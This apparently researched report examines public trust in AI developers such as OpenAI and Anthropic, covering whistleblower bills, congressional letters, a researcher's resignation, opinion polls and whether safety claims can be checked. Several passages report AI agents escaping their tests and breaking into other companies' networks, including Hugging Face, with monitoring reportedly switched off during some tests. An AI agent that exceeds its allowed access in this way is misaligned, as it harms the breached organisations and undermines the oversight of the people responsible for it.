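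The bill would make retaliation easier to prove. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with the dismissal. Under the bill, someone in her position would need to show only that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The bill would probably not have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over his communications with METR, because METR is not one of the bodies entitled to receive reports.

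European law goes furthest on public disclosure. The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects people who go public if their earlier reports got no proper response, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. Contracts cannot remove these rights. The EU's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. An engineer in San Francisco could use it, but would probably struggle to use European law against an American employer that dismissed them.

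### The letters of August 2026

In August 2026, House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that had escaped their tests. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*, Representatives Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the letter to OpenAI, which had 29 signatures, and the letter to Anthropic had 22. News reports counted 51 House Democrats, which is correct only if nobody signed both letters.

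The members cited a technical failure as their reason. Anthropic's agents had reportedly entered the networks of three companies, and OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face. But many of the members' questions were about the companies' conduct, such as how OpenAI had monitored its agents and what Anthropic had changed since. Reuters had reported that monitoring was switched off during some earlier OpenAI tests. As with Meta's chatbot rules, the harm got lawmakers' attention, and they then asked what the companies had known and done.

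### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

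Some reports said Coxon had served for three years, and others said four months. The three years cover his research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, gives four months for Anthropic alone. He had therefore seen much more of OpenAI than of Anthropic. Solender also reports that he gave up his equity. Anthropic was about to go public, so this was a financial sacrifice that signaled he meant what he said, even if little of it had vested after four months.

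Colleagues still at the company agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Another employee, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years.

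Unlike the exit agreements or the memos about Altman, these statements revealed what staff believed rather than something the company had done wrong. Coxon accused both companies of recklessness, but he did not identify a broken promise or a hidden test result. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies were under, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers carried on because they expected a less careful rival to overtake them if they stopped.

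Hubinger's honesty about a frightening belief, weeks before a stock market listing, arguably counts in favour of Anthropic's openness. But he was also saying that Anthropic did not yet have the ability to make superintelligence safe. Mayer and colleagues' definition of integrity requires principles that the truster accepts, and many people would reject the principle that a company may take a one-in-ten risk of extinction because a competitor might take a bigger one.

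Toner (2024), in *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, had already told senators two years earlier that many people building advanced AI thought it could be "incredibly dangerous". She quoted Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation. Sceptics have long suspected that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon said his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and he had little to sell because he was leaving the industry.

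Whistleblower laws would do little to protect someone like Coxon. Bullock and Arnold expect the federal bill to exclude fears of highly speculative future harms, and it does not cover public statements. Congress wrote it to address concealed dangers, but the companies acknowledged the danger Coxon described.

### What Congress and New York did

Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats with a handful of Republicans, had called for urgent action. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Democrat Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" that would let a person shut an AI system down. Republican Nathaniel Moran warned against haste because "we need AI to flourish".

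Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea Lieu had also raised privately with House Democratic leaders. Solender's sources thought it had wide support, though some members worried that it would take work from their own committees. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to back it.

Some lawmakers were unmoved, and support for a select committee was not necessarily a sign of alarm. The senior Democrat on one House or Senate committee said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and thought that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. The lawmaker still supported a select committee, partly so that other committees' staff would not have to spend time learning about AI.

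More bills followed the next week. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy planned to introduce his own kill-switch bill, but that senators did not expect it or the Sanders and Hawley bills to advance. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. The House had only a few working days left before a six-week election recess.

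New York City's council moved faster, scheduling a hearing for 5 October and inviting Coxon, Kokotajlo and the former Google DeepMind researcher Alex Turner, along with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after the council speaker, Julie Menin, warned they could face subpoenas. SpaceX's AI unit did not respond, and the council subpoenaed it. Menin had proposed giving whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. The council was also considering bills to let injured people sue developers and to require outside checks on some systems.

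As of early December, there was no report that either chamber of Congress had passed the whistleblower bill or any of the September proposals. The White House had obtained voluntary commitments from developers, but these are not law.

### Conduct, harm and party control

Several of the measures that got attention in September were already in a draft bill that Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte had published in June. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) has sections on transparency, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers. Coxon's resignation cannot have prompted the bill, but the 2024 revelations may have, at least in Trahan's case, since she had asked OpenAI about whistleblower protections.

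The same draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte also led an earlier attempt to override state laws while sponsoring the House version of the whistleblower bill. A lawmaker can evidently support whistleblowers without wanting much regulation. Whistleblower protections require little of developers, who comply by not retaliating, so supporting them is a weaker sign of distrust than supporting licences or compulsory audits.

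The Senate's handling of two bills from May 2025 suggests that visible harm prompts faster action than misconduct. The whistleblower bill was still in committee 14 months later, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue, passed the Senate during the scandal over Grok's sexualised images. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) dates its passage to 13 January 2026. However, the Senate had already passed an earlier version in 2024, so the scandal may have affected only the timing.

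Fears about jobs explain little of the early response, since none of the 2024 letters gave job losses as a reason for writing. Household concerns may have mattered more to Republican leaders in 2026. House Speaker Mike Johnson chose a narrow bill on data centres as the AI measure to bring to a vote in the week after Coxon's resignation.

A crowded agenda and indifferent leaders probably did more than industry lobbying to stall the whistleblower bill. Grassley chaired the Judiciary Committee, but the Senate had sent his bill to the committee on health, education, labour and pensions. Bullock and Arnold saw no substantial industry opposition to the bill in mid-2025, and one venture capitalist known for resisting AI rules had welcomed similar protections in SB 53. Companies may have lobbied privately. Blumenthal complained in 2024 that technology companies always say they favour regulation,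 "just not that regulation", but they had more reason to fight bills on licensing or liability than the whistleblower bill.

Lawmakers' power to act on a revelation depended largely on which party controlled Congress. Democrats ran the Senate in 2024, so Blumenthal could call insiders to testify. In 2026 Republicans ran both chambers, and House Democrats could only write letters and ask for hearings. President Trump largely dismissed fears about AI as scaremongering, according to *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026). Other factors also mattered, because Hawley could not get a vote even from his own party's leaders. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) also found wide disagreement within each party, though Democrats generally wanted stricter rules.

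Many Democrats told Solender in September that they would take up AI in 2027 if they won a majority. They won both chambers in November, so from January the members who wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic can hold hearings themselves. Any bill will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

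## What opinion polls show, 2023 to 2026

The members of Congress who questioned OpenAI in 2024 named the revelations that worried them, but pollsters have rarely asked the public about those revelations. They usually ask about AI in general, less often about AI companies as a group, and only occasionally about one company or its chief executive. An answer to one of these questions is a poor predictor of answers to the others, since someone can fear losing their job to AI, think well of OpenAI and never have heard of Sam Altman.

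### Views of AI

The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. This rise came after ChatGPT's release and before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. In June 2026, after almost three years of revelations, the share was again 52%, and only 9% were more excited (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*).

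In March 2025, YouGov asked 1,132 adults to pick words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 54% chose "cautious", 47% "concerned" and 44% "skeptical" (YouGov, 2025). When YouGov repeated the question a month after OpenAI's Pentagon deal, the figures for "cautious" and "concerned" were the same, but "skeptical" had fallen to 38%, a drop only just larger than sampling error would explain (YouGov, 2026).

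Other measures did get worse. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. In Morning Consult's polling, the share who did not trust AI at all rose from 27% in August 2025 to 36% in May 2026 (Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026). In September 2026, 39% told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier (International Business Times, *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI*, 2026). But Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that favourable views of AI rose from 42% to 46% between September and October.

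Morning Consult also tracks trust in individual AI brands, and the Axios Harris Poll 100 ranks the reputations of well-known companies. The table lists these results alongside some of the events that became public between polls.

| Subject | Pollster and question | Earlier result | Later result | Made public in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Pew: more concerned than excited | 52% (August 2023) | 52% (22–28 June 2026) | Board crisis, exit agreements, Musk trial |
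| AI | YouGov: "concerned" about advances | 47% (5–7 March 2025) | 47% (31 March–2 April 2026) | Meta's chatbot rules, Tumbler Ridge, Pentagon deal |
| AI | Gallup: AI will reduce US jobs | 73% (2025) | 79% (4–11 May 2026) | Meta's chatbot rules, Tumbler Ridge, Pentagon deal |
| AI | Morning Consult: do not trust AI at all | 27% (August 2025) | 36% (6 May 2026) | Grok's sexualised images, Tumbler Ridge, Pentagon deal |
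| AI | Reuters/Ipsos: negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) | Jacob Coxon's resignation |
| AI | Navigator: favourable view | 42% (September 2026) | 46% (1–5 October 2026) | OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers |
| One company | Harris: OpenAI's rank among 100 companies | 68th (6–18 March 2024) | 68th (13 February–3 March 2026) | Exit agreements, resignations, restructuring |
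| One company | Morning Consult: trust minus distrust in OpenAI | April 2025 | 2.2 points lower (April 2026) | Restructuring, suicide lawsuits, Pentagon deal |

Pew's results are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that revelations drove public opinion. Concern rose when the product arrived, then stayed level through three years of scandals. But Pew asks about AI in daily life, and someone could lose faith in OpenAI without becoming more worried about that. Pew published the 2026 result about a week after Coxon's resignation, but it conducted the interviews before the Hugging Face break-in, so the result doesn't reflect any reaction to the break-in.

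Small differences in wording produce large differences in results, so only repeats of the same question can show a trend. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, only 20% agreed there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending human civilisation.

Poll results also depend on how pollsters find respondents. Roser left out polls of people who sign up to take surveys, because letting anyone join can badly bias the results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel. YouGov also relies on people who sign up, so its trends are more useful than its exact percentages.

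### A month of warnings

Unfavourable views of AI fell from 51% in September to 45% in interviews conducted on 1–5 October by Navigator, a progressive polling project. They fell even though Coxon and other AI insiders had warned of catastrophe a few weeks before the interviews, and the Wall Street Journal had reported on OpenAI's three dismissals the day the interviews began.

Republicans' opinion of AI seems to have dipped and then recovered. Their favourable views exceeded unfavourable ones by 17 points in December 2025, fell 1 point behind in September 2026, and were 15 points ahead in October. Men aged 55 and over followed the same pattern. The September warnings may have hurt opinion of AI for only a few weeks, though an unusual September sample would produce the same pattern.

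Donald Trump had also held a summit with technology companies in the meantime and promoted AI under a new name, "Super Intelligence", which may have reassured some Republicans. However, 59% of Americans told Navigator they had heard little or nothing about his order adopting the name. Americans were probably even less likely to have noticed an argument over who had read an executive's email.

### The Harris reputation ranking

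The Axios Harris Poll 100 is one of the few public measures that cover OpenAI both before and after the exit agreements became public. Harris asks Americans which companies have the best and worst reputations and uses the answers to list the 100 most visible. People in a second group then rate listed companies they say they know, judging qualities such as trust and character. Each company's score combines ratings from about 325 people.

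OpenAI entered the ranking in 2024 in 68th place with a score of 71.8, behind Microsoft in 18th with 77.5, according to Axios' *X vs. Nvidia*. The ratings date from 6–18 March 2024 (Axios, 2024), four months after the board crisis and two months before Vox published the exit papers. In 2026, OpenAI was 68th again and Anthropic was 15th, Axios reported.

OpenAI's two identical ranks are weak evidence that its reputation had not changed, because a rank also depends on how other companies do. The 2026 list included 22 companies that were not on the 2025 list (Giles, 2026, *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*).

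Small differences in score also produce large differences in rank. In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI were 50 places but only 5.7 points apart, or about nine places per point. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by 20 points (an invented figure), a score based on 325 people would have a margin of error of about 2.2 points, or 19 places. OpenAI's reputation could have risen or fallen noticeably without changing its rank.

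Harris also changed its scoring in 2026, adding a measure of how relevant a company is to people's lives and dropping the measures of growth, innovation, values and good causes. Axios (2026) says the new scores differ from the old ones by 0.1 points on average, but the change could matter more for an AI company that people rate highly on innovation and poorly on values.

The timing of the interviews makes the 2026 result harder to interpret. They ran from 13 February to 3 March, and OpenAI's Pentagon deal became widely known around 28 February. If Harris spread its interviews evenly, about a fifth took place on or after that day. If the deal had cut OpenAI's score by five points among those interviewed then, the overall score would have fallen by about one point. On the same assumption, more than half of the interviews followed the report that OpenAI had not told the police about the Tumbler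 Ridge attacker.

Anthropic first appeared in the ranking in 2026, so it has no earlier score (The Washington Times, 2026). Harris chose the 100 companies from a survey in December 2025, so the Pentagon dispute did not put Anthropic on the list, though it may have raised the company's score. The 15th place reflects only the views of people who said they knew the company, who were a minority.

The clearest change is the wider gap between Republicans' and Democrats' ratings of OpenAI. Republicans rated the company 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. If the parties were equally represented and OpenAI's average had not changed, Republicans' ratings would have risen by about 5.5 points and Democrats' would have fallen by the same amount. A stable average could therefore hide a loss of trust among Democrats.

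Revelations about OpenAI probably don't explain most of that loss. Axios reported widening partisan gaps for Nvidia, Meta, TikTok and X too, and the chipmaker Nvidia had faced no comparable series of revelations by then. The Harris Poll (2026) attributes the split to Democrats' worries about jobs and concentrated power, and to the Trump administration's embrace of AI. Anthropic's gap was only 1 point despite its quarrel with Trump, but most of the interviews took place before that quarrel peaked.

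### Trust in each company

Morning Consult's tracking is better suited to comparing companies. The pollster asks people every day whether they trust a brand "to do the right thing", and they can say they have no opinion. The percentages below are from March and April 2026, and the last column compares April 2026 with April 2025.

| Brand | Trust | Distrust | No opinion | Change in trust minus distrust |
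|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini (Google) | 38% | 15% | 47% | +6.0 |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | +1.4 |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | −2.2 |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | −5.0 |
| xAI | 9% | 11% | 80% | −5.5 |

OpenAI's fall was small for a year that included the flattering update, the restructuring fight, several lawsuits over suicides, Tumbler Ridge and the Pentagon deal. The other nine leading AI brands that Morning Consult follows fell by an average of 1.3 points, and OpenAI's fall was less than one point larger than that. OpenAI's own conduct therefore probably did not have a large effect on the public as a whole.

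Meta AI and xAI lost more, and both had controversies involving sexual content and children that year. But Perplexity, an AI search company not involved in those controversies, lost 5.4 points, so something other than scandal can evidently cause a drop of that size.

People also trusted OpenAI's product more than the company. In the United States, trust minus distrust was 18 points for ChatGPT and about 9 for OpenAI. Part of the difference may come from people who know the chatbot but not its maker. Both figures fell slightly over the year, ChatGPT's by 1.4 points, so there is no sign that people lost trust in the company but not in the product.

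Results from other countries suggest that local conditions matter more than OpenAI's conduct. Trust in ChatGPT rose by 9.9 points in India, 4.6 in Britain and 4.5 in Germany but fell in the United States, even though OpenAI's leaders and record were the same everywhere. It fell more in Australia (6.5 points) than in Canada (3.1 points), where the Tumbler Ridge shooting took place. But news coverage differs between countries, so Americans may have heard more about the company's behaviour than Indians did.

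### Leaders most people don't know

In Navigator's October poll, 65% of people were not familiar with Altman, despite the court records and magazine articles about the dispute over his honesty. For Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the figure was 83%. Altman's ratings were 13% favourable and 22% unfavourable, and Amodei's were 6% and 12%. Among people with an opinion, 37% liked Altman and 33% liked Amodei. Anthropic's higher place in the Harris ranking therefore does not seem to come from its chief executive's popularity.

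A poll that doesn't let people say they don't know can make this unfamiliarity look like hostility. In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology executives they trusted to act responsibly on AI. *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that 69% did not trust Altman. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) reported that 31% trusted Altman and 24% trusted Amodei. Altman's figures add up to 100%, so the poll apparently counted everyone as trusting or distrusting him. Many of those who did not trust Amodei had probably never heard of him.

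Poll questions about leaders as a group avoid the problem of naming individuals, but they cannot link distrust to anything a particular leader did. In November 2026, Pew found that 33% of Americans had confidence in technology leaders, the lowest share for any group it asked about (Ludwig, 2026, *Key finding*). Respondents could lack confidence because of Elon Musk's politics, Mark Zuckerberg's social networks or Altman's exit agreements. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a question from 13 November, also covered the leaders of all the major AI companies together.

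### Rival explanations for distrust

Few people think well of AI companies' conduct. In Morning Consult's May 2026 survey, 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were generally credible and trustworthy, and 13% agreed that the companies were upfront about the risks of their products. A third said the companies dismissed or played down legitimate concerns, and 31% said they put profit above the public good. These complaints about benevolence and integrity were nearly as common as complaints about misinformation (39%) and jobs (38%). People may have formed these views from specific revelations, or they may assume the same of any large technology company.

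Fear of losing work is the most plausible alternative explanation. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64% named job loss as a fear, and it was the most common fear in every state. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in a year. Company executives have encouraged this fear. Amodei warned of a "serious employment crisis", and Altman called such messages "fear-based marketing", according to Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026).

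Worry about jobs also fits the timing of the decline in trust. Average trust in the AI brands that Morning Consult tracks peaked in October 2025 and then fell. Laughlin links the fall to deepfakes, to mental health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and to layoffs that technology companies attributed to AI. None of these was mainly a revelation about how a developer makes decisions. But worry about jobs cannot easily explain differences between companies, because Amodei has been unusually outspoken about job losses and trust in Anthropic still rose slightly.

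Energy costs have caused local conflict. Axios reported that in 2025, opposition and other obstacles blocked or delayed 48 data centre projects worth more than $150 billion. In Morning Consult's survey, people who expected AI to have a bad effect on energy prices outnumbered those who expected a good one by 13 percentage points, compared with 8 points for job opportunities "for people like you". Energy prices are thus a source of resentment, but they affect opinion of the whole industry rather than of OpenAI in particular.

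Party loyalty explains part of the recent change. Average trust in AI brands fell among Democrats from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, but stayed near 18 among Republicans. Still, concern about AI was common in both parties in Pew's June survey, with 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans more concerned than excited.

Distrust of technology companies predates most of the revelations. In the 2018 survey that used OpenAI as its example of a nonprofit, people had no more confidence in OpenAI than in technology companies generally. In 2026, Morning Consult's respondents trusted AI companies to use AI responsibly slightly more than they trusted large technology companies, and more than they trusted the federal government. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons disliked AI companies, but YouGov's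 *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* found tobacco and gambling companies far more unpopular.

These causes can also reinforce one another. People who fear for their jobs may be more willing to believe that AI executives lie, and people who already believe that may dismiss the executives' promises of new jobs. Comparing how common each complaint is in a single survey cannot show which came first.

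### Why use grows anyway

Americans have come to use AI more and trust it less. Morning Consult found that the share who said they used chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. In Navigator's October poll, 56% used AI at least weekly, up seven points from December. YouGov (2026) found in February that 63% had used AI and 58% did not trust it much or at all.

Some of this apparent contradiction comes from combining the answers of different people, since a country can have both enthusiastic users and hostile non-users. But Navigator found that 35% of people with an unfavourable view of AI used it anyway. If that also means weekly use, they were about 16% of all adults (35% of the 45% who disliked AI) and about 28% of weekly users.

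These users can judge many answers for themselves. In Morning Consult's survey, people who trusted themselves to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who did not by 16 points, while people who distrusted AI companies outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 points. Users need little faith in a developer's integrity to check a recipe or a draft email, but they need much more to believe that it would withhold a dangerous model. Growing use is therefore weak evidence that they trust the company on safety.

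### Trust in companies and support for regulation

Distrust could still matter if it leads people to demand stricter laws. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. The survey measured trust in AI companies by asking how much people trusted them, whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, and whether an AI's creators could control all its current and future versions.

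People who trusted the companies more were less likely to support regulation. Bullock and colleagues measured this in standard deviations, which describe how much people's answers typically vary. After they accounted for demographics and for trust in government and in AI itself, people one standard deviation more trusting of companies were 0.27 standard deviations less supportive of slowing AI development and 0.11 less supportive of banning some advanced forms of AI.

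When Bullock and colleagues also accounted for how dangerous people thought AI was, the link between trust in companies and support for slowing AI development fell to 0.14, and the link with support for bans disappeared. Perceived risk was a much better predictor, at 0.49 for slowing development and 0.59 for bans. The researchers suggest that trust in companies may matter mainly because it makes AI seem less risky.

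Even if lower trust in AI companies causes people to support slowing AI development, a drop in trust of half a standard deviation would raise that support by only about 0.2 points on the survey's seven-point scale. The survey cannot establish cause because each respondent answered it only once. People who dislike regulation may trust companies for that reason, or a general faith in business may explain both attitudes.

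The interviews ended months before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and Americans were already sceptical of AI companies' motives. When asked whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits, they gave an average answer of 3.2 on a scale where 1 meant no, 4 meant not sure and 7 meant yes. The public therefore had less trust to lose when the revelations came.

### What a before-and-after study would need

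To settle whether a revelation changed trust in an AI developer, pollsters would need to ask identically worded questions about that company, by name, and its rivals before and after the news. They would need separate questions about ability, benevolence and integrity to tell whether people had come to doubt the company's honesty or its skill. They would also have to ask whether people had heard the news.

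The last question matters because national averages can hide a strong reaction among the people who heard the news. If 20% of adults heard about a revelation and 15% of them stopped trusting the company, national trust would fall by three points, which an ordinary poll of 1,000 people could easily miss. If those who heard included congressional staff, journalists and potential recruits, the effect on the company could be much larger than one would expect from a three-point drop.

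Detecting small changes in trust requires large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 45%, pollsters would need about 1,570 people with an opinion in each of two surveys, one before the event and one after. At the levels of awareness Morning Consult recorded, that would mean surveying about 2,800 adults each time for OpenAI and 5,800 for Anthropic. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce these numbers, because differences between individuals would no longer obscure the change, but it could also make respondents pay more attention to AI news.

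Scandals are unpredictable, so measuring their effect on trust requires polling that is already under way. Morning Consult tracks brands daily, collecting between 700 and 5,000 responses a month for each brand in each country, or roughly 160 to 1,170 a week. At the upper end, comparing the two weeks before 28 February 2026 with the two weeks after could detect a fall of about six points in trust in OpenAI, if opinions were fairly evenly divided. If the analysis also used Google's figures for the same weeks as a comparison, it would be far more informative than two annual rankings.

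## Whether a developer's safety claims can be checked

Polls can show how many people trust a developer, but not whether its safety claims are credible. Suppose OpenAI announces that it has tested a new model and found no serious danger. Someone who remembers the exit agreements and the researchers' dismissals has to decide whether to doubt the announcement because of them, though neither involved a false test result.

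### From conduct to credibility

The argument that they are a reason for doubt has four steps:

1. The claim rests on tests that the company ran in private.
2. A private test is reassuring only if outsiders would probably have heard about a bad result.
3. Gag clauses, dismissals and broken promises make it less likely that they would have heard.
4. Outsiders should therefore believe the claim less, even if the tests were sound.

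An example with invented numbers shows how much the second step matters. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and that the company's tests would find such a flaw 90% of the time. The company announces that all is well unless a bad result becomes public. If 90% of bad results would become public, the announcement should lower the outsider's estimate from 20% to about 5%. If only 30% would, the estimate should fall only to about 15%.

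The tests are equally good in both cases. Better tests would barely help the second company, because even if they found 99% of serious flaws, the outsider's estimate would still be about 15%. If bad results would never come out, the estimate would stay at 20%. Secrecy is therefore a reason to disregard a company's assurances, but not in itself evidence that its models are dangerous.

The third step depends on what the company did. OpenAI's exit agreements stopped former employees from criticising it, which closed one way for a bad result to become public. Dismissing METR's technical contact may have narrowed another, whatever the reason. The dispute over the Superalignment team's computing power did not involve silencing anyone, but it matters because outsiders took a public statement about safety to promise more than the team received.

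Conduct in one department may be weak evidence about another when different people are in charge of them. The lawyers who drafted OpenAI's exit papers did not run its safety tests, but the senior executives who signed those papers also have power over releases. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group, an internal body that reviews risks. As long as leaders can override the group, their honesty matters to anyone relying on its work.

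A badly managed company can also test its models well. This is consistent with the argument, which is about what outsiders can know, not how good the tests are. There is also evidence that bad news sometimes gets out of OpenAI. The company disclosed incidents with agents during training that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and the chair of its safety committee testified about delayed releases.

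The argument matters more for claims about in-house models or dangers that ordinary users would never encounter than for everyday faults, which users soon find themselves.

The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's rivals. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises a post that calls Anthropic untrustworthy. The post alleges that the company's leaders led early investors and staff to believe it would release only "second-best" models, and then released some frontier models. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's exit papers, because an impression is harder to prove than a signed contract.

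### Signals that cost something

A careless company can publish the same assurances as a careful one, so outsiders learn more from costly signals. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner examined such signals in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. According to Toner, the paper led Sam Altman to try to remove her from OpenAI's board.

Imbrie and his co-authors define costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a political, reputational or monetary loss if it backs down. They describe four mechanisms, which the table applies to later events at AI developers.

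| Mechanism | How the sender pays | Example from a developer | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Loses face by breaking a public promise | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause | The company can rewrite the promise and put up with the criticism |
| Sunk costs | Pays at the start, whatever happens later | Giving up revenue by withholding a finished model | Outsiders can't see how much revenue was at stake |
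| Instalment costs | Keeps paying in the future | Altman's promise of continuing access for outside evaluators | The company can stop once attention fades |
| Reducible costs | Pays at the start but may recover the money | Research that makes models easier to interpret | It may pay for itself, so an insincere company might do it too |

One of the paper's case studies compared the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-4 to Anthropic's decision to delay its chatbot Claude, and treated the delay as the more successful signal. In April 2026, Anthropic combined the two approaches. It published a 244-page document on Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and withheld the model from the public because it was so good at cyberattacks, according to *The Deferral Trap*. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so they could strengthen their defences first.

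Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic held the model back, so a company may delay a release without having promised to. The delay probably cost it revenue, but it also advertised how powerful the model was. A company that is ahead of its rivals loses less by waiting than one in a close race. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards. The US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days, citing national security, so officials evidently did not think Anthropic's own judgement was enough.

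Binding commitments are stronger than public promises because someone else can enforce them. OpenAI could reinterpret its Charter on its own, but California can take the company to court over the conditions it accepted in 2025. Voluntary disclosure is a credible signal only when a company reveals something damaging that would probably have stayed hidden.

A signal may persuade few doubters even when sending it requires a sacrifice. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments on how Americans reacted to signals about the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least. By the same logic, Anthropic's admirers may have seen the Mythos delay as proof of restraint, while its critics may have seen it as marketing.

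### How outsiders score developers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the Biden administration. The companies had promised, for example, to let outside experts test their models for dangers and to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own published documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

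OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only in July 2024. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

OpenAI could rank first in the year of the exit agreements because Wang and colleagues did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis, so former employees' complaints could not lower its score. A company could earn the point for empowering its trust and safety teams from its own documents, regardless of what those teams said. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke a commitment, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good security reasons not to publish how they guard their model weights.

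The study based its approach on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores how much developers disclose about their models. These scores are useful for finding out what a company has made public, but a high score does not mean the disclosures are true.

The Future of Life Institute draws on a wider range of evidence, including journalism and companies' answers to a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. These are the results for the five American companies:

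| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | F | D− | D | F | D |

OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition but still came second. It narrowly led on risk assessment because it ran a broader range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. This result is credible because one of the reviewers founded Encode, a group that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025. But the reviewers graded OpenAI before its agents attacked Hugging Face and before it dismissed three safety researchers.

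The grades also reflect the institute's own priorities. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which has little to do with how carefully the company tests its current models. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, so its grades can't resolve doubts about a company's honesty.

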